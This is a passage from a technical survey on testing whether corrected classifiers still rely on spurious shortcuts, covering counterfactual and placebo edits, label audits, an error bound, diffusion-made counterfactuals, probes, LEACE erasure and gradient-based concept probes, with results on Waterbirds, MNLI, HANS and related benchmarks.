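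It helps to change the birds, the wording and the editing tool one at a time before changing them all together. Suppose the corrected model's flip rate is 2% on the kind of edit used to correct it, 3% on new birds, 4% with new wording and 14% with a new tool. The model has then probably learned to recognise the original tool. The ERM model needs to be tested on the same edits, because some edits have weaker effects on every model. If its flip rate with the new tool is 16%, the corrected model's 14% is hardly an improvement, even if the ERM model's rate on the original edits was 30%.

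As with any other test data, nobody should use these edits to choose settings.

Natural photographs that break the correlation are a useful cross-check because they are unedited. Plumb and colleagues tested their corrected COCO detector, without further training, on SpatialSense and on UnRel, which shows objects in unusual relations. They report improvements on both. For birds, the equivalent would be photographs of ducks on lawns and sparrows beside lakes. The standard Waterbirds test set is a weaker check because every image is a cut-out bird on a pasted background. Natural photographs also differ from each other in ways unrelated to the shortcut, so they complement held-out edits but can't replace them.

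### Gains that don't carry over to new types of edit

Joshi and He (2021) provide the best direct evidence that edit types matter in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. They used the crowdworkers' edits of SNLI that Huang and colleagues studied and similar edits of BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. Each edit changes the correct label.

Joshi and He used linguistic rules to sort the edits into types. The three types with enough SNLI examples for training were replacing a few words ("swimming" becomes "running"), inserting words, and replacing a short phrase. For each type, they trained RoBERTa on 700 originals and their 700 edited versions, and compared it with RoBERTa trained on 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. They tested on edits of the same type and of five other types, with five random seeds. For BoolQ, they kept the training set at 9,427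 examples and replaced some ordinary ones with 683 edits of one type. The table shows changes in accuracy, in points, relative to training on ordinary data.

| Dataset | Edits in training | Same type of edit | Average over the other types | Worst of the other types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Word replacement | +4.5 | −4.7 | −6.3 |
| SNLI | Insertion | +4.4 | −6.4 | −14.3 |
| SNLI | Phrase replacement | −1.5 | +0.5 | −3.1 |
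| BoolQ | Word replacement | +11.6 | +8.2 | +1.7 |
| BoolQ | Negation | +10.3 | +1.1 | −2.6 |
| BoolQ | Phrase replacement | +6.6 | +6.4 | +2.3 |

In five of the six rows, the model did better on the type of edit it had trained on than on the other types. On SNLI, models trained on word replacements or insertions did worse on other types of edit than a model trained on no edits. The model trained on insertions gained more than four points on insertions but lost 14.3 points on negation edits, so testing it only on insertions would have missed the loss.

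Phrase replacement transfers better than the other types of edit, and Joshi and He suggest this is because it is a broad category that includes much of what the others do. Edited data also helps more on BoolQ, though even there the gain from negation edits almost disappears on other types of edit. Accuracy varied by up to five points between seeds on some SNLI tests, so averages over several test types are more reliable than any single comparison.

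Joshi and He kept the training set at 1,400 examples and found that accuracy on MNLI rose as they added more types of edit. Adding more edits of the usual mix helped less. Edited data helped on MNLI only below about 2,000 training examples, and ordinary SNLI data did better beyond that. They also checked Huang and colleagues' suspicion that the edits had strengthened the link between negation and "contradiction". Among SNLI examples with a negation in the hypothesis, the share of contradictions was indeed higher in the edited data. On MNLI examples where the hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise, models trained on edits scored 55.7%, compared with 63.3% for models trained on ordinary data.

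### Why partial edits can do harm

A small linear model explains how this happens. Each example has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, core features $x_r$ and shortcut features $x_s$, all normally distributed around a mean that depends on the label:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r,\, \sigma_r^2 I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s,\, \sigma_s^2 I)$$

Least-squares regression on this data gives weight to both kinds of feature, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. Suppose someone edits each example to flip its label, moving the core features to the mean of the other class, a displacement of $-2y\mu_r$, and leaving the shortcut features unchanged. In the combined set of original and edited examples, each value of the shortcut appears equally often with both labels, so the shortcut's weight drops to zero and the model relies only on the core features.

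That result assumes that the edits change every core feature. If they change only one set, $x_{r1}$, and leave another set, $x_{r2}$, alone, then $x_{r2}$ also appears equally often with both labels. The regression can't distinguish it from the shortcut and gives it zero weight too. Joshi and He prove that when all variances and the lengths of $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ equal one, the model trained on partial edits does worse than the model trained on no edits if

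$$\lVert \mu_{r1} \rVert^2 < \frac{1+\sqrt{13}}{6} \approx 0.77$$

Error here is the squared difference between the model's output and the ideal model's output, on test data where the shortcut carries no information about the label. Roughly, partial edits do harm when the edited features carry less than 77% of the core signal.

A language-guided correction changes the shortcut and keeps the label. The theorem covers the reverse case, so it doesn't apply directly, but there is a similar risk. If an editor replaces the open water but leaves the reflections under the bird, the model learns that open water is uninformative, while the reflections still predict the label. The model would pass a test made with the same editor, because those edits would leave the reflections in place too. Removing the reflections in the test edits would expose the problem.

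### UNMASK's tests after the correction

Ravuru and Srivastava deliberately kept their edited examples out of the retraining data, so that they could use them as a test of the corrected models. If the edits had gone into training, they argue, nobody could separate less reliance from an effect of the edits themselves, and accuracy would be the only measure left. They compare the mean probability shift before and after correction as a proportional reduction:

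$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{|\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{after}}|}{|\overline{\Delta p}_{\text{before}}|}$$

Before correction, removing the pattern "more than two shared words" lowered BERT's probability of "entailment" by 15.0 points. If the drop after correction were 6 points (an invented figure), the correction would have reduced the pattern's effect by 60%.

The reduction needs two further checks. The first is to run the same test on a newly trained ERM model, because the pairs were originally used to decide which patterns the model relied on, which tends to exaggerate the "before" figure. The second is to test an edit that changes the core feature, because a correction can make a model less confident about everything, which shrinks all its probability shifts. If replacing an entailed hypothesis with a contradictory one also moves the corrected model's probabilities 60% less than before,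 the model has become less sensitive in general and may still rely on shared words as much as on anything else.

Ravuru and Srivastava tested on HANS, the challenge set for word overlap. HANS is built from templates, not from MNLI, so its wording, sources and construction differ from those of the retraining data. On BERT, a product of experts that also balances each pattern across labels did best. It scored 64.99 ± 4.44% over three seeds, 12.58 points above ERM, and lost at most 1.2 points on ordinary MNLI data. The plain product of experts did about as well, at 63.8%. On RoBERTa, ERM already scored 74.48%, and the same method added 4.08 points.

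Half of the HANS examples are entailments, so a model that always answered "entailment" would score 50%, close to ERM's 52.4%. A model that scored 65% could be getting every entailment right but only 30% of the non-entailments, so much of the shortcut may remain. HANS also tests only word overlap, which three of UNMASK's ten patterns describe, and doesn't test the negation patterns.

Ravuru and Srivastava put less trust in the standard worst-group accuracy for MNLI, which groups test examples by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation word. "Negation in the hypothesis" is also one of the patterns that defines the groups for retraining. A method that equalizes these groups in training should therefore do well on new sentences grouped by nearly the same rule, even if the model has only learned to treat the listed words differently.

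A gain on HANS doesn't establish that the description of the shortcut mattered. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, trained language inference models on rewritten sentences and tested them on HANS. A baseline model trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM) scored 59.0%. Models trained on rewrites selected by two versions of a diagnostic procedure scored 62.4% and 62.8%, while a model trained on all 12 kinds of rewrite, with no diagnosis, scored 64.7%. In this experiment, diagnosing the failure first gave no advantage on HANS over using every kind of rewrite.

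### When worst-group accuracy and flip rate disagree

Alavi's procedure, PEEL, tries candidate edits, such as replacing the background, and uses an automatic validator to reject those that seem to change the label. It keeps the types of edit that change the model's output and retrains the model on edited images. On Waterbirds, the edits are exact because the program has an outline of each bird and can place it on a new photograph of land or water without an image generator.

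Applying these edits to the test birds shows how often each method's predictions still depend on the background. Each gap in the table is accuracy on the bird's usual background minus accuracy on the other background. All figures are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Landbird gap | Waterbird gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.1% | 13.7 | 21.8 | 13.1% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 80.6% | 13.9 | 13.3 | 12.9% |
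| Group DRO | 86.3% | 9.8 | 8.0 | 9.6% |
| DFR | 92.2% | 2.0 | −0.1 | 8.4% |
| PEEL, last layer only | 87.7% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 3.4% |
| PEEL, whole network | 94.0% | 0.2 | −0.4 | 1.5% |

*Just Train Twice* raised worst-group accuracy by 6.5 points, but a new background still changed its predictions about as often as before. Judged by worst-group accuracy alone, it would have looked like a partial success. The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. DFR was 4.5 points more accurate than last-layer PEEL in the worst group, but its predictions flipped more than twice as often.

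DFR's results are the hardest to interpret. Its accuracy hardly differs between backgrounds, which suggests that water no longer pushes predictions toward "waterbird", but 8.4% of its predictions still change when the background does. The model may respond to details of particular backgrounds in ways that cancel out on average, or many of its predictions may be so close to the decision boundary that any change would flip them. Each edit inserts a land or water background at random, so about half of the swaps replace land with land or water with water. A separate flip rate for those swaps would distinguish general sensitivity from reliance on water, but Alavi reports one rate for all swaps.

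PEEL's flip rates come from the same kind of edit it trained on, so they aren't independent evidence that it removed the shortcut. Its accuracy on the benchmark's test images provides some, though those images are also pasted composites.

### Placebo edits

A placebo edit measures how much editing itself changes a model's output. If a water-to-land edit lowers the probability of "waterbird" by 12 points and a lake-to-ocean placebo edit lowers it by 5, the change from water to land accounts for about 7 points of the drop.

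Alavi found out how much the choice of placebo matters. In one version of PEEL, a program compares images that are hard for the model with images it classifies confidently, and a language model proposes a feature that might distinguish them. The program then edits that feature and compares the change in the model's output with the change caused by a placebo, called a null edit. At first, the null edits were a slight change in brightness and a slight blur. On one Waterbirds model, replacing the background moved the score by 9.9 on average, while blur moved it by 3.0 and brightness by 0.01, so almost any background swap would have a larger effect than the null edits.

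On models that PEEL had already corrected, the test flagged 9 of 28 edits targeting shortcuts the correction had covered. It also flagged 10 of 30 placebo edits, which replaced a feature with another example of the same thing, such as one lake with another. This happened partly because the program had chosen images on which the model was extremely confident or extremely unconfident, and any large edit moves the model's confidence on such images back toward the middle. When Alavi used the like-for-like replacements as the null, both counts fell to zero and every shortcut found in the first round still passed. Alavi added this null after seeing the main results, so it needs confirmation on new data.

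If the null is too weak, a researcher would reject corrections that had worked. A placebo that partly changes the named feature causes the opposite error, accepting corrections that failed. For example, a lake-to-ocean edit that also turns the shore from grass to sand might remove some of the cue, and subtracting its effect would understate the model's reliance on that cue.

### Auditing the labels of edited examples

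An edit can also change the correct label, which distorts the measured reliance on the shortcut. The placebo doesn't catch this, so someone has to look at a sample of edits and count how many changed the label.

Bad labels also damage the correction. In another experiment, Alavi built a version of Waterbirds with both a background shortcut and a watermark. Alavi simulated bad edits by pasting in a bird of the other class and keeping the old label. PEEL's audit checked 50 edits of each type and discarded the bird swaps because all 50 were bad. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2% with the audit and 85.6% without it.

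Finding no bad labels in an audit of 50 edits doesn't prove that the full set has none. If 5.8% of all the labels were bad, a sample of 50 would still contain no bad ones about 5% of the time, so Alavi uses 5.8% as the upper limit. All the audits in the paper are automatic, using the known construction of the image where possible and a second model elsewhere, which is weaker than the human audit by Ravuru and Srivastava. In their sample, a person also checked whether each edit had removed the pattern, and 98 of 100 had.

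### A bound on the error under the edits

Alavi combines the accuracy test, the edits and the audit into one upper limit on the model's error. Suppose that $\tau$ types of edit are under test. With probability at least $1-\alpha$,

$$\text{err}_Q \;\le\; \widehat{\text{err}}_P + \varepsilon_v + \max_t \frac{\widehat{\Gamma}_t + \varepsilon_t}{1-\bar\delta_t}$$

$$\varepsilon_v = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\alpha)}{2n_v}}, \qquad \varepsilon_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(3\tau/\alpha)}{2n_t}}$$

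The left side is the error rate on any mixture of ordinary and validly edited inputs. One example has 2,000 labelled inputs, 2,000 accepted edits of a single type, an audit of 100 edits and a 95% confidence level.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\widehat{\text{err}}_P$ | Share of the labelled inputs that the model gets wrong | 10% |
| $\varepsilon_v$ | Allowance for chance in that sample ($n_v$ = 2,000) | 3.2% |
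| $\widehat{\Gamma}_t$ | Share of accepted edits that change the prediction | 4% |
| $\varepsilon_t$ | Allowance for chance in that sample ($n_t$ = 2,000) | 3.2% |
| $\bar\delta_t$ | Upper limit on the share of bad labels, given 6 in the audit | 13.2% |

The limit on bad labels is an exact (Clopper–Pearson) bound. If the true rate were higher than 13.2%, a sample of 100 would contain six or fewer bad labels less than about 1.7% of the time. The whole bound is

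$$0.10 + 0.032 + \frac{0.04 + 0.032}{1 - 0.132} \approx 0.215$$

so the error is at most 21.5%.

When an edit keeps the label, the model can be wrong on the edited copy only if it was wrong on the original or changed its answer. The error on valid edits is therefore at most the original error plus the rate of changed answers on those edits. But the observed rate is measured over all edits, including those with bad labels, and in the worst case every change happened on a valid edit. Dividing the observed rate by the share of valid edits allows for this. According to the paper's disclosure, AI tools drafted its proofs, but this one is short and uses standard inequalities, so a reader can check it by hand.

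Without an allowance for chance, the estimate would be 10% + 4%/0.94, or about 14.3%. Most of the gap between this and the bound comes from the two samples of 2,000. Four times as many inputs and edits would lower the bound by about 3.4 points, while an unlimited audit that confirmed a 6% rate would lower it by only 0.6 points. In Alavi's experiments on Waterbirds with watermarks, the bound held in all 20 cases but was loose, ranging from 7.8% to 8.9% when the measured errors were 1.6% to 1.8%.

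The bound leaves out a good deal:

- It covers only the types of edit in the test, one at a time. It says nothing about a second shortcut or about two edits applied to the same image.
- It limits average error and not the error of any group. If backgrounds were random, waterbirds on land would make up about 12% of the Waterbirds images, so a model could get every one of them wrong and still satisfy a 21.5% bound.
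- It assumes that the validator's decisions don't depend on the input. Suppose that the validator accepts edits only of images the model already gets wrong, and that the edits never change its answer. The error on accepted edits is then 100%, while the bound stays close to the error on ordinary inputs.
- The labelled inputs, the edits and the audit must all be new. Data that helped to find the shortcut or train the correction doesn't qualify.
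- The audit has to be free of errors and separate for each type of edit. Ravuru and Srivastava's human audit also found 6 bad labels in 100, but it pooled many patterns from two datasets, so its figure can't go straight into the formula.

### Counterfactuals made with diffusion models

Exact edits require an outline of the object and a shortcut that can be replaced separately from it. Where such edits aren't possible, as with a pacemaker in a chest X-ray or the sex of a person in a portrait, researchers usually use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (Weng, Pegios and colleagues, 2023) introduces FastDiME, a diffusion-based method designed to add or remove a shortcut without changing the diagnosis.

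The method first adds noise to the image, then removes it step by step. At each step, the gradient of a separate classifier, trained to detect the shortcut, steers the image toward "no pacemaker", and penalties keep it close to the original. The classifier works badly on noisy images, so an earlier method, DiME, ran a complete denoising process at every step to get a clean one. Weng and colleagues estimate the clean image directly from the noisy image $x_t$:

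$$\bar{x}_t = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\bar\epsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

Here $\bar\epsilon$ is the model's estimate of the noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the share of the original signal's variance that remains at step $t$. This made the method about 20 times faster. To limit accidental changes, the method also compares the estimated clean image with the original at each step, marks the pixels that differ most, and restores the original everywhere else.

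Weng and colleagues also check whether their image edits can reveal a shortcut. They build three training sets in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the positive examples contain the shortcut and train a classifier on each. Then they flip the shortcut in a balanced set of test images and measure how much each classifier's confidence changes. If the edits work, the change should be largest for the 100% classifier and smallest for the 50% one. Anyone using a new editing tool for a held-out test could start with the same check. If the edits affect a heavily biased classifier and a balanced one about equally, a small effect on the corrected model isn't evidence that the shortcut is gone.

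The most important way a generated edit can fail in a test is by leaving the shortcut in place. Alavi also ran PEEL with an image generator on Waterbirds and the other benchmarks. The generated edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of cases, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted ones changed the true background. Suppose a model changes its answer on 20% of images when the background really changes. If only 14% of the edits change the background and the rest have no effect, the measured flip rate is 2.8%, and a heavily biased model looks almost unbiased. An audit of the labels doesn't detect this, because an edit that changes nothing also preserves the label, so someone has to check separately that the named feature changed.

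An edit can also change too much. The restoring step in FastDiME suits a pacemaker, which takes up a small part of the X-ray, but offers little protection when the shortcut is a background that fills the frame. Automatic checkers don't reliably catch these edits either. In Alavi's test, a network trained to propose its own edits learned to paint over the object, but CLIP, acting as the validator, accepted 79% to 92% of these edits.

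A third problem arises if the classifier being tested also steers the edit, because the edit may then exploit that classifier's quirks without producing a realistic change. Weng and colleagues avoid this by steering with a different classifier. The classifier that steers the test edits should also differ from any that steered the edits used for training during the correction.

Sex can't be separated from the rest of the image in a CelebA portrait, so no exact edit exists. In one of Alavi's three runs, the audit discarded the generated edits that changed a person's sex directly and left only an edit of beards and an irrelevant one. In the other two, no edits survived and PEEL returned the original model. Worst-group accuracy averaged 42.8%, compared with 43.5% for a control without edits. When generated edits fail this badly, natural photographs, such as those of blond men, may be the only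 usable test, despite the weaknesses described earlier.

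## Testing whether the model still uses the feature internally

Counterfactual pairs test only a model's outputs, and for some features, such as a person's sex in a portrait, nobody can make the edits reliably. Researchers can also examine the representation, the list of numbers that the model's last hidden layer computes for each input. The representation may contain the shortcut whether or not the prediction depends on it, and a correction often removes only the dependence.

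### A feature can be present and unused

Most classifiers end in a linear layer, which multiplies the representation $z$ by weights $w$ and adds a constant to get a score. Suppose the bird classifier's representation has only two numbers. The first is +1 for the shape of a waterbird and −1 for the shape of a landbird, and the second is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. With invented weights and no constant, a waterbird gets these scores:

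| Model | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Score on water | Score on land | Probability of "waterbird" on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 2 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| Corrected | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 87% |

The second number identifies the background with perfect accuracy in both models, but changing the background moves the ERM model's score by 3 and the corrected model's score by only 0.2. In general, if changing the background moves the representation by a vector $\Delta$, the score changes by $w \cdot \Delta$. Whether the model uses the feature therefore depends on $w \cdot \Delta$, while $\Delta$ determines whether the feature is readable.

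### Training a probe

A probe is a small classifier that reads a feature from the representation. To train one for water:

1. Freeze the model and run images through it, saving the representation of each.
2. Label each image by its background and ignore the type of bird.
3. Balance the set, so that water and land are equally common within each type of bird.
4. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the background from the representation.
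5. Score it on images that neither the model nor the probe trained on.

Without the third step, a probe trained to predict the background and tested on images like those in the Waterbirds training set could reach 95% accuracy using only information about the bird.

A probe's accuracy means little without comparisons. A flexible probe may memorise its training data, so one control replaces the real labels with random ones. For example, a researcher can give each bird species an arbitrary "yes" or "no" and use the same labels for training and test images. If the probe scores 90% on water and 85% on the arbitrary labels, most of its success comes from its flexibility. A second control probes the same network with random weights, because even an untrained network passes on some information about its input. A third probes the uncorrected ERM model to show what the correction changed.

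The probe's own preferences can also distort the comparison. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, analyse linear classifiers trained with the usual L2 penalty. They rewrite the penalty in coordinates where every direction of the representation has a variance of one:

$$\tau \sum_{k} \frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Here $v_k$ is the weight on direction $k$ in the new coordinates, $\lambda_k$ is that direction's original variance, and $\tau$ sets the strength of the penalty. For the same weight, the penalty is one twenty-fifth as large on a direction with variance 25 as on one with variance 1, so training favors high-variance directions, where shortcuts often lie.

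Whitening removes this preference by rescaling the representation so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. In a simulation, Holstege and colleagues gave each example a core feature, a shortcut with five times the core feature's scale that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. The ordinary classifier relied on the shortcut and used the noise features to fit the examples where the shortcut disagreed with the label. For a large whitened dataset with more noise features than examples, their theorem gives weights of about 0.97 on the core feature and 0.004 on the shortcut.

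Comparing probes before and after a correction can mislead because a penalised probe favours directions with larger scale. If retraining doubles the scale of the water direction without adding information, the probe may read water more easily, and the representation will seem to contain more of the shortcut. Whitening both representations first would guard against that, but it can inflate noise when the representation has about as many dimensions as there are examples, so Holstege and colleagues adjust the variances before rescaling. The same preference affects a refitted last layer, which is itself a linear probe for the label.

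### Corrected language models that encode the shortcut more readably

Corrections can even make a shortcut easier to read from a model's internal representations. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, trained BERT on the language inference datasets SNLI and MNLI, and on FEVER, which has about 180,000 claims paired with evidence that supports the claim, refutes it or does neither. They corrected the models for known shortcuts and probed the representation that feeds the final layer.

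Their probes looked for three features: a negative word in the hypothesis (or the claim), a hypothesis whose words all appear in the premise, and a hypothesis that is a subsequence of the premise. For each feature, they kept all the examples that had it and an equal number that didn't. Since most pairs with full word overlap are probably entailments, a probe could partly detect the label rather than the feature. They checked this by splitting the probe data by label and found the same trends.

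The corrections all use a weak model that captures the shortcut, and none needs a written description. The weak model sees only hand-picked shortcut features, trains on a small subset of the data, or is a very small network. In debiased focal loss, it lowers the weight of examples it finds easy:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (1-p_{b,i})^{\gamma}\, \log p_{m,i}$$

Here $p_{b,i}$ and $p_{m,i}$ are the probabilities that the weak model and the main model give to the correct label. With $\gamma = 2$, an example has a weight of 0.01 if $p_{b,i} = 0.9$ and 0.36 if $p_{b,i} = 0.4$. Mendelson and Belinkov also tested a product of experts and confidence regularization, in which a new model learns from a teacher whose predictions are softened on examples where $p_{b,i}$ is high.

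They measured how easily a probe reads the feature by how well it compresses the labels. The probe trains on a first block of examples and predicts the next, then trains on both and predicts a third, and so on. Encoding each label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe gave to that label. Compression is the number of bits needed under random guessing divided by the number needed with the probe. For 1,000 balanced yes/no labels, random guessing takes 1,000 bits, so a compression of 3.2 means the probe takes about 313. Unlike accuracy alone, compression is lower when the probe needs many examples to learn the feature.

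The table shows some of the MNLI results for word overlap, averaged over five seeds. The last column is accuracy on HANS pairs that share all their words but are not entailments, where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on hard HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained BERT | 1.4 | 59.7% | – |
| Pretrained BERT | 1.9 | 77.4% | – |
| Fine-tuned with ERM | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
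| Product of experts, hand-picked features | 4.0 | 91.7% | 65.3% |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
| Debiased focal loss, small network | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

The untrained network already gets 59.7% instead of 50%, so it belongs among the controls. Ordinary fine-tuning makes the overlap much easier to read, and every correction on MNLI makes it easier still, while accuracy on the hard pairs rises. Strengthening the correction by raising $\gamma$ from 1 to 4 also raised compression.

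The pattern is weaker on SNLI and FEVER. On SNLI, two corrections improved accuracy on the hard pairs but left overlap slightly less readable than in the ERM model. On FEVER, compression for negative words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31. Mendelson and Belinkov report that models with larger gains in robustness tend to have higher compression, with positive correlations in six of seven comparisons, up to 0.757. But each correlation covers only six to eight models, and none would be significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, so the direct comparison with the ERM model on MNLI is stronger evidence.

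One possible explanation is that the corrected models encode everything more readably. Mendelson and Belinkov tested this with nine linguistic properties, such as tense and subject number. Average compression was higher than in the ERM model for all nine, but the increase was at most about 7% for eight of them, compared with 13% to 53% for word overlap. Compression for the ninth, sentence length, rose by half, though the ERM model's figure varied widely between seeds. A general effect therefore explains little of the rise for word overlap.

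A model may need to detect a shortcut in order to resist it. If a classifier learns to check word order whenever two sentences share all their words, it has to represent that overlap. Mendelson and Belinkov say that an increase in how readable the shortcut is isn't necessarily bad. A researcher who treated a readable shortcut as proof that a correction had failed would have rejected every correction on MNLI, including one that nearly doubled accuracy on the hard pairs.

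### What last-layer retraining changes

Last-layer retraining separates whether a model encodes a feature from whether it uses that feature, because it freezes the representation. A probe for water on that representation gives exactly the same result before and after the correction, but Kirichenko and colleagues raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9% with this method.

They explain the gain by testing ERM models on birds against a plain grey background. A model trained on the standard data scored 73.8% in the worst group on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. A model trained only on images of waterbirds on water and landbirds on land scored 38.4% and 94.0%. The models could recognise birds, but their last layer gave too much weight to the background.

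Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, traced the effect to individual units. They trained two-layer networks on strings of +1s and −1s, where one rule (the core feature) determined the label and a simpler rule (the shortcut) agreed with it most of the time. The hidden units divided into a group that computed the shortcut and a group that computed the core feature. The shortcut remained readable long after the network learned the core feature if it agreed with the label in 90% of examples, but faded if it agreed in about 60%. Last-layer retraining worked mainly by shrinking the weights on the shortcut units relative to those on the core units.

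A short calculation shows why balanced data has this effect. Suppose the core units contribute $\gamma_c$ to the score of the correct label. The shortcut units contribute $\gamma_s$ when the shortcut agrees with the label, which happens in a share $\lambda$ of examples, and $-\gamma_s$ otherwise. The average loss is proportional to

$$-\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log \phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s), \qquad \phi(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

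The value of $\gamma_s$ that minimises this loss depends on how far the network has learned the core feature:

| Share of examples where the shortcut agrees | Core feature not learned ($\gamma_c = 0$) | Partly learned ($\gamma_c = 2$) | Learned very well (large $\gamma_c$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 2.94 | 1.75 | 1.47 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the best $\gamma_s$ approaches $\tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$ as $\gamma_c$ grows without limit, not zero as Qiu and colleagues write. This limit is 1.47 for the 95% case. So on unbalanced data, some weight on the shortcut lowers the loss however well the network has learned the core feature. On balanced data, the best weight is always zero.

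Most of this evidence comes from small networks and artificial data, and the calculation assumes that each unit serves only one feature. For images, Qiu and colleagues refitted the last layer once to predict the shortcut and once to predict the core feature. Few units had large weights in both, which suggests that the two features rely on mostly separate units there too. In a large network, many units probably respond a little to both, so $w \cdot \Delta$ is a better measure than a list of shortcut units. It needs only the average change in the representation when the background changes, and a few hundred counterfactual pairs are enough to estimate that.

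### What a probe result can establish

A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can read the feature from the representation, but not that the model's own last layer uses it. The probe therefore can't refute a claim that a correction reduced reliance on the feature.

A failed probe is more informative if it reads the layer just before the final linear one. If no linear classifier can tell water from land better than chance there, the average representation is the same for both, so the final layer's average score can't differ between them. Individual predictions may still change with the background in ways that cancel out on average. The probe also needs enough data to detect a weak signal. At earlier layers, a failed linear probe rules out less because later layers can combine features nonlinearly.

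### Erasing the feature's direction

A causal test changes the representation and observes the prediction. The simplest version takes the direction $u$ along which the feature varies, as a vector of length one, and removes it:

$$z' = z - \big((z-\bar z)\cdot u\big)\,u$$

Here $\bar z$ is the average representation. After the edit, every image has the same value along $u$, and the share of predictions that change measures how much the model used that direction.

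Any change to the representation may flip some predictions, so the test needs a control that erases or disturbs something else by the same amount. Removing a random direction is usually too weak. The last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers, and a random direction holds on average only 1/2,048 of their total variance, while the background may hold many times more. A fairer control moves each representation by the same distance in a random direction $r$:

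$$z'' = z - \big((z-\bar z)\cdot u\big)\,r$$

With many random directions, the researcher can see how unusual the real one is. A direction that carries an irrelevant feature, such as which way the bird faces, makes a good additional control because it lies in a part of the representation that real images vary along. The test is then run on both models. These figures are invented:

| Model | Predictions changed by erasing water | Predictions changed by a random shift of equal size |
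|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22% | 4% |
| Corrected | 6% | 4% |

The excess over the control falls from 18 points to 2, so the corrected model depends much less on the water direction. If the random shift also changed far fewer predictions after the correction, the model might just have become more confident about everything. The same $u$ works for both models if the correction changed only the last layer, but if it changed the whole network, the researcher has to find $u$ again in the new representation.

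### LEACE and the cost of erasing too much

Removing one direction may leave other directions from which a probe can still read the feature. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, erases everything that a linear classifier could use and changes the representation as little as possible. For a feature with two values, such as water and land, it has a simple formula. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the average representations for water and for land, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the representations. Then

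$$z' = z - \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\bar z)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta$$

The fraction is a linear estimate of how much "water" the image contains, and the formula subtracts that fraction of the water-land difference. The water and land averages are then identical, so no linear classifier can beat a constant guess. "Closed form" means the formula gives the answer directly, without training an eraser step by step.

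LEACE can also remove information about the label when the shortcut and the label are correlated. Suppose a researcher fits it to images in which 95% of the birds have their usual background. A linear classifier that recognised every bird would also guess 95% of the backgrounds correctly. Since LEACE rules out any linear classifier that beats a constant guess on the background, it must also remove much of the information about the birds. Fitting it on a set where all four groups are equally common avoids this.

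Ravuru and Srivastava used LEACE as a correction, erasing the directions of the surface patterns that their counterfactual tests had confirmed. BERT's ordinary accuracy fell by about 15 points on MNLI and from 80.09% to 62.56% on SNLI, while RoBERTa's fell by only 2 points on SNLI. BERT probably lost accuracy partly because some of the patterns are real evidence about the label, since a hypothesis that repeats the premise's words is more often an entailment.

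On CivilComments, the same method raised worst-group accuracy from 58.97% to 65.41% for BERT and from 55.66% to 64.55% for RoBERTa. The gain for BERT is half the gain from DFR. The main results don't include a random erasure of equal size, so it's unclear how much of the damage on MNLI or the gain on CivilComments is specific to the named patterns.

The film review experiment shows most clearly how erasure can mislead as a test of reliance. Editing out individual sentiment words had hardly changed the classifier's probabilities, but erasing the directions for the same word patterns cut its accuracy from 92.07% to 72.22% in a single run. Ravuru and Srivastava explain that erasure removed the sentiment of the whole review, which the edits had preserved. From the erasure result alone, a researcher would have concluded that the model relied heavily on those words. An erased direction can encode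 much more than the feature it is named after, so accuracy on the core task after erasure belongs in the reported result.

### Gradient probes

The tests so far need someone to label the named feature. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) look for directions that behave like shortcuts using only the ordinary class labels. They cut images into patches and decompose the last hidden layer's activations into about ten "concepts" per class. Each concept is a direction that tends to respond to something recognisable, such as sea or feathers.

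They then take an image that the model gets wrong and ask how its representation $a$ would have to change to reduce the loss $L$. One large gradient step gives

$$a' = a - d\,\nabla_a L$$

where $d$ is the step size. The model's weights stay fixed. If the model missed a waterbird, its shape is already in the image, so the step tends to add sea. If the model called a landbird a waterbird, the step tends to remove sea. A concept's score is the average of how often it appears in the first case and how often it disappears in the second, minus any changes in the opposite direction.

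Suppose the sea concept is active in 1 of 10 missed waterbirds before the step and 8 of 10 afterwards, and in 9 of 10 false waterbirds before the step and 2 of 10 afterwards. The rate rises by 0.7 in the first group and falls by 0.7 in the second, so the score is 0.7. Vitry and colleagues found that Waterbirds concepts scoring above 0.55 were reliably dominated by background, and they flagged those concepts.

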